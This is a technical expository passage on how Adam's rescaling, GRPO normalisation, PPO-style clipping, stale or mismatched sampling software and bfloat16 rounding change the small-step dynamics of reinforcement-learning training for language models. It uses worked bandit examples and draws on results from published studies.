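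## Optimisers, clipping, stale data and rounding in language-model training

Software for training language models usually rescales the gradient, reuses samples, draws them from a policy slightly different from the one being updated, and rounds the weights. These are all departures from taking a plain step along a fresh, unbiased gradient estimate. Some vanish as the step size goes to zero, but others change the differential equation that the updates approach, so a theorem about gradient flow may not describe even very small steps.

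### Adam's continuous limit

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the sampled gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

After correcting both averages for having started at zero, it takes the step

θ ← θ + ηm/√v.

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. With the usual values of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the averages m and v cover roughly the last 10 and the last 1,000 steps. Multiplying every gradient by 100 multiplies both m and √v by 100, so the update stays almost the same. A parameter with a steady gradient moves by about η per step, however small that gradient is.

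If β₁ and β₂ stay fixed while η goes to zero, the parameters barely move in the time it takes to refresh the averages. With exact gradients, m then approaches the gradient and √v its absolute value, so the limit is

dθ/dt = sign(∇J),

where the sign is +1, −1 or 0 for each parameter. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) describe this limit in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*. Expected reward still never falls, because it now rises at a rate equal to the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. The path and the speed are different, though.

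In the three-armed bandit with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, gradient flow took 35,000 units of time to raise the best arm's probability from 0.01 to ½. Under the sign flow, the logits of the two better arms at first rise at speed 1, and the third arm's falls at the same speed. When expected reward passes 0.9, at about t = 3, the second arm's advantage becomes negative and its logit starts to fall. The best arm's probability reaches ½ at about t = 5.

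The sign flow can also end at a different solution from gradient flow. In the two-parameter model where every point with ab = 1 is optimal, gradient flow from (2, 0) ends at about (2.06, 0.49). From the same point, the sign flow raises both parameters equally and ends at about (2.41, 0.41).

With sampled gradients and a fixed batch size, g keeps varying even when the parameters hardly move. The limiting velocity is then the long-run average of m/√v at the current parameters, which *Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer* (2024) calls the Adam vector field. Its zeros can differ from those of the gradient. Suppose a parameter's sampled gradient is +10 one time in ten and −1 otherwise, so its average is +0.1. If both running averages covered only the latest step, Adam would move the parameter by −η nine times out of ten, against the average gradient. With β₂ = 0.999, v stays near 10.9 and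 the parameter drifts in the right direction by about 0.03η per step.

When v is nearly constant, as in this last case, the average velocity is close to

E[g]/√E[g²],

a form that *A Stochastic–Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (2026) also derives. The denominator contains both the mean gradient and the noise, so Adam's speed depends on the ratio between them.

Adam cancels the gradient's scale only if that scale changes slowly over the averaging window of v. If gradients shrink tenfold within 100 steps, √v still reflects the earlier, larger gradients, so the updates shrink too. *Watch Your Step* (2026) proves an extreme version of this for a class of supervised models. Under certain learning-rate schedules, continuous-time Adam eventually follows gradient descent with momentum, with the relative scaling of the parameters fixed.

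#### Keeping the noise in the limit

Malladi and colleagues derive a diffusion for Adam, a continuous limit that keeps the gradient noise. If noise of standard deviation σ dominates the gradient, Adam's divisor √v is close to σ. After k steps, the parameter has drifted by about kηE[g]/σ and moved randomly by about √k·η. To keep both terms as η goes to zero, they let σ grow in proportion to 1/η and β₁ and β₂ approach 1. Then k steps correspond to a time of kη², compared with kη for plain gradient steps. They also show that no such diffusion exists when the noise is much smaller than the gradient.

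The diffusion for Adam implies that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size, whereas the plain-gradient diffusion stays the same when the learning rate and batch size grow in proportion. Going from 256 to 1,024 responses per update would therefore double Adam's learning rate and quadruple 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂.

When Malladi and colleagues raised the batch size from 256 to 8,192 in tests on small image classifiers, accuracy fell by at most 3 percentage points. They did not test policy gradients. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) objects to their proof of the rule for RMSprop, which is roughly Adam without momentum, because the rule preserves the differential equation but changes its starting point and therefore the random path.

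### Small gradients under Adam and GRPO

Razin and colleagues prove that policy gradient raises expected reward slowly if the initial policy's responses earn nearly equal rewards, because the objective is almost flat there. For a reward of 0 or 1, the variance of the reward is J(1 − J), where J is the expected reward, so it is small when the policy almost always fails. The proof covers plain gradients, which GRPO and Adam both rescale.

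When a policy chooses between one correct and one wrong response, each with its own logit, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes each logit change at a speed equal to the average standard deviation within a group. If J is the probability of the correct response, this speed is √(J(1 − J)) in very large groups, which is much larger than the speed without the division, J(1 − J), when J is small. Small groups lose most of this gain because nearly every group contains only failures and contributes nothing. A group of G responses has exactly one success with probability close to GJ, and its standard deviation is then √(G − 1)/G, so the average speed is about J√(G − 1).

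The table below compares these speeds with Adam's. In the last column, each step averages 64 samples, the baseline is the true success rate, and v is treated as constant.

| Success rate J | Plain gradient | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of 16 | Adam, exact gradient | Adam, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.10 | 0.037 | 1 | 0.63 |
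| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 1 | 0.08 |

Raising the success rate from 0.0001 to ½ takes about 5,000 units of flow time with the plain gradient, 1,300 with GRPO in groups of 16, and 14 with Adam and 64 samples. The methods need different learning rates, so only the growth of these times as the initial success rate J falls is comparable. The time is proportional to 1/J for the plain gradient and for GRPO with small groups. For Adam, it grows like log(1/J) if the gradients are exact, and like 1/√J if they are noisy and successes are common enough to keep v roughly constant.

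The slow progress that Razin and colleagues prove for plain gradients is therefore not guaranteed under Adam, although low reward variance still slows training when noise dominates. Adam also does not boost a single low-variance prompt relative to the others in a mixed batch, because it rescales each parameter's gradient after summing the gradients from all the prompts. In the example above, the plain gradient for a prompt with a success rate of ½ is 2,500 times as large as for one with a success rate of 0.0001, and Adam preserves that ratio. GRPO reduces it to 50 in very large groups but only to about 1,250 in groups of 16.

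*SocialRL* (2026) treats GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards as a change in the learning rate, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the group size. This works if every prompt has the same standard deviation, but the standard deviation varies with a prompt's difficulty and changes as the policy improves.

#### Comparisons of Adam with plain steps

Testing Razin and colleagues' result under Adam directly would mean training the same model on rewards of different variance, once with Adam and once with plain gradient steps. Published comparisons are mostly of final scores. Mukherjee and colleagues found that plain gradient steps matched AdamW in RLVR, and they also examined why. After 50 steps, the standard deviation of √v across parameters was about 22 times smaller in RLVR than in supervised fine-tuning. If √v were the same for every parameter, Adam without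 momentum would follow the same path as the plain gradient at a different speed.

This measurement is inconclusive because the values of √v were also lower in RLVR. Halving every gradient would halve the spread without changing Adam's updates, so the relevant quantity is the spread relative to the typical value.

They also found that the running average m had almost no alignment with the next gradient, with a cosine similarity of −0.007, compared with 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning, so momentum adds little useful information. On Qwen3-8B with responses of up to 3,000 tokens, the average score was 55.6 for AdamW, 55.8 for plain steps, 57.5 without momentum and 47.1 with momentum but no rescaling. Most of the drop to 47.1 comes from two contests with 30 problems each, so it may be partly due to chance.

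AdamW and plain steps reached similar scores by different paths. In the mathematics runs on this model, AdamW visibly changed about 9% of the weights, while plain steps changed about 0.01%.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of collapse in unsupervised RLVR when tasks share parameters with coupling strength λ. Switching from plain steps to Adam changes the growth rate of collapse from proportional to λ² to proportional to λ, but the critical number of tasks still scales like 1/λ².

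### Clipping and repeated updates

When PPO and GRPO reuse a batch, they clip the ratio

ρ = π_θ(a | s)/π_old(a | s),

where π_old is the policy at the start of the round. The clipped objective is the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where A is the estimated advantage and ε is often about 0.2. An action with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once ρ exceeds 1 + ε, and one with a negative advantage stops once ρ falls below 1 − ε.

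With a fixed number of updates per round, clipping stops mattering as the step size shrinks. In the two-armed bandit with equal starting probabilities, the better arm's ratio reaches 1.2 after 0.82 units of flow time, but eight updates of size 0.01 cover only 0.08. Reusing a batch increases the noise because all N updates repeat the same sampling error. Over flow time t, the accumulated error is typically proportional to √(Nηt), as it would be with single steps of size Nη, so it also goes to zero with η.

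At ordinary step sizes, the probability ratio can still move outside the clipping range. Clipping removes an action's own contribution to the gradient, but Adam's momentum and updates for other actions, which share the same parameters, can still change that action's probability.

#### The first-order condition

A response of T tokens needs a correction for its whole probability, which is the product of T token ratios. This product varies too much to be useful for long responses. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, explain when separate token ratios can replace it. If each ratio is 1 + δᵢ, then

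Π(1 + δᵢ) = 1 + Σδᵢ + products of two or more δ's.

The token-level objective keeps only the first two terms. Its gradient is exact when the sampling and current policies are identical and stays accurate while they are close.

The approximation can be inaccurate even when each token's ratio is close to 1. If 1,000 tokens all have a ratio of 1.001, the product is 2.72, but the approximation gives 2. With ratios of 1.0001, the values are 1.105 and 1.1.

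GRPO's division by response length gives less weight to each token of a long response, which breaks this match even when the two policies coincide. GRPO's small-step limit is therefore not the gradient flow of expected reward. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, adding the division lowered the scores but left training stable, which fits Suk and Duan's suggestion that it stabilises training.

Their experiments used a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, which activates only a few of its subnetworks, called experts, for each token. Each update used 1,024 responses, and each round had one, two, four or eight updates. With two or four updates, training collapsed early if they omitted either clipping or routing replay, a technique that reuses the experts selected when the response was generated. With one update, the basic policy gradient with a correction for software differences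 worked best. The stable recipes reached similar peak scores whether they used one update per round or several.

Expert selection makes this case harder than the theory of smooth objectives suggests, because a tiny parameter change can switch a token to a different expert and make its probability jump. Smaller steps make switches less frequent per update but do not shrink the jumps. Routing replay removes the jumps by fixing each token's old choice of experts, so it optimises a slightly different policy.

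### Solving each round to the end

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses an extreme version of GRPO without clipping, which maximises the objective completely before drawing new samples instead of taking a few small steps per round. The new policy can be any distribution over responses, and the objective includes a penalty of weight τ on the KL divergence from a fixed reference policy, which is also the starting policy.

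Suppose the previous policy has a success rate of p. Correct responses then have an advantage of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) and wrong ones −p/√(p(1 − p)). The solution multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(A/τ) and normalises. The two advantages differ by 1/√(p(1 − p)), so the success rate pₙ after round n satisfies

log-odds(pₙ) = log-odds(p_ref) + 1/(τ√(pₙ₋₁(1 − pₙ₋₁))).

A small constant added to the variance, 10⁻⁵ in Mroueh's plots, keeps the last term finite. Each round starts again from the reference policy and uses the previous round only to set the size of the boost.

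A fixed point is a success rate that this rule leaves unchanged. Because the boost is always positive, every fixed point lies above p_ref when p_ref is between 0 and 1. There can be several, and the sequence need not converge to any of them. Mroueh proves convergence from nearby starting points if the slope of the rule at the fixed point p* is between −1 and 1. Ignoring the small constant, this means

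τ > |2p* − 1|/(2√(p*(1 − p*))).

Two cases show how this compares with small steps.

| Reference success rate | τ | Success rate after rounds 1 to 4 | Limit of the small-step flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.75, 0.72, 0.70, 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 0.35, 0.0015, 0.14, 0.0018 | 0.0086 |

With one correct and one wrong response, the flow of the same penalised GRPO update has the same fixed points as the full solutions. The flow's success rate rises steadily from p_ref and stops at the first fixed point. In the first case, the full solutions overshoot this value but converge to it. In the second case, the slope at the fixed point is about −1.06, so the full solutions keep alternating between high and low success rates. The flow's endpoint is therefore not enough to predict where fully solved rounds end.

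Real training lies between these extremes. Mroueh trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with τ = 0.1 and ten updates per batch, and the average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. At this τ, the recursion predicts that the log-odds of success rise by at least 20 in the first round, which would make success nearly certain on any prompt the model could sometimes solve.

Some success rates did rise quickly to 1, but others oscillated, and the recursion does not predict oscillation here. Prompts the model never solved at the start can explain part of the low average, since their predicted success rate stays at zero. Mroueh attributes the remaining distance from the fixed points to computational and statistical errors. Another theorem allows for such errors, but only if their total over all rounds stays small.

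### Stale samples and mismatched software

Training systems often use one program to generate responses and another to compute gradients. The two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights, because they perform the arithmetic in different ways or at different precision. Zheng and colleagues separate this from staleness by splitting the token ratio into two factors:

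π_θ/μ_old = (π_old/μ_old) × (π_θ/π_old).

Here μ_old is the policy that generated the response, as the sampling program computes it, and π_old is the policy that the training program computes from the same weights. The first factor measures the mismatch between the two programs, and the second measures how far training has moved the policy since it generated the response.

If responses are a fixed number of updates old, the second factor approaches 1 as the step size shrinks. The first factor does not change. Without a correction, it adds a bias b(θ) to every update, and the small-step limit is

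dθ/dt = ∇J + b(θ).

A small sampling bias can change the policy that training reaches. Suppose a bandit has two arms with rewards of 1 and 0.9, and the sampling program picks the better arm with a probability 0.01 lower than the training program computes. If the learner uses raw rewards without a baseline, the average update reaches zero when the training program computes a probability of about 0.90 for the better arm, whereas gradient flow takes that probability to 1. With smaller steps, training still approaches the same wrong policy. Subtracting the mean reward of the samples removes the problem here, but is not guaranteed to do so when actions share parameters.

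The clearest measurement of the effect of rounding comes from Zheng and colleagues' runs with one update per round, which have no stale data. As a deliberately severe test, they sampled in 8-bit arithmetic and trained in 16-bit. When they removed the correction for this mismatch, training collapsed quickly and the policy's entropy dropped sharply. Training remained stable with the correction, capped at a ratio of 5 to limit noise.

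A form of routing replay that copies the sampling program's choice of experts lowered the measured divergence between the two programs, but it did not improve scores in these runs, and training still collapsed without the correction. Ma and colleagues had earlier found a benefit from this technique. Zheng and colleagues suggest that shorter runs and higher sampling precision may explain the difference.

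Staleness is harder to judge from the weights alone. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that over 98% of 16-bit weights had the same value eight updates later, the longest lag that earlier work recommends. The policies may have differed more than this figure suggests, because changes to a small share of the weights can still alter the output.

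### Rounding

Most of this training uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that stores seven binary digits of a number's fraction. The gap between neighbouring representable values therefore grows with the size of the number. The gap is 2⁻¹³, or about 0.000122, between 1/64 and 1/32, so a weight near 0.02 has to change by about half that, 0.000061, to round to a new value.

With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a typical Adam update changes the weight by about 0.000003. If the software stored the weight only in bfloat16, rounding would erase every such update, and the weight would be unchanged even after a million of them. Reducing the learning rate would make more weights stop moving, and in the limit of zero step size none would move.

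Software usually avoids this by keeping a master copy of the weights in float32, a 32-bit format, where small updates can accumulate. Miahi and Belilovsky describe this as the standard arrangement. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, note that the training library verl keeps its optimiser states and gradient sums in float32. In the example, the bfloat16 weight then stays fixed for about 20 updates in the same direction before jumping by 0.000122.

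The model still computes its outputs and gradients from the rounded weights, so even as the step size η goes to zero, the updates follow the gradient at a point slightly away from the master weights. The size of this error depends on the number format. In float32, updates that are too small also leave a weight unchanged, but for weights near 0.02 the threshold is about 10⁻⁹, roughly 3,000 times smaller than the Adam update above.

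Miahi and Belilovsky measured the effect in GRPO runs on five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, about 99% of the bfloat16 weights stayed the same from one update to the next, although about 99% of the gradients were non-zero. The size of the weights alone is enough to predict that 95% to 98% would stay the same. Learning rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ made training unstable, so raising the rate was not a practical fix.

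Zhu and colleagues found that between 36% and 92% of weights had the same bfloat16 value before and after a full RLVR run, compared with 0.6% to 19% for supervised fine-tuning. A higher learning rate removed most of this effect. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the share of unchanged weights gradually falls as training continues, as expected if small updates accumulate.

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding alone can't explain why so many weights stay the same, because training keeps float32 copies of them. A rough calculation supports this. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a weight near 0.02 that always moved in the same direction would travel 0.003 in 3,000 steps, about 25 times the gap between adjacent rounded values. If the direction were random at each step, it would typically travel only 0.000055, less than half a gap. Weights that still look unchanged after thousands of steps have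 probably received updates that mostly cancelled, so steady motion along a flow describes their training poorly.

A finer 16-bit format would help only partly. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) proposes FP16 to remedy the software mismatch. FP16 stores ten binary digits of the fraction, which makes its gaps eight times smaller than bfloat16's over its normal range, but the weight near 0.02 would still need to change by about 0.0000076 to round to a new value. Full float32 storage removes most of the apparent sparsity, according to work by Shenfeld and colleagues that Zhu and colleagues cite, but it did not improve task performance.
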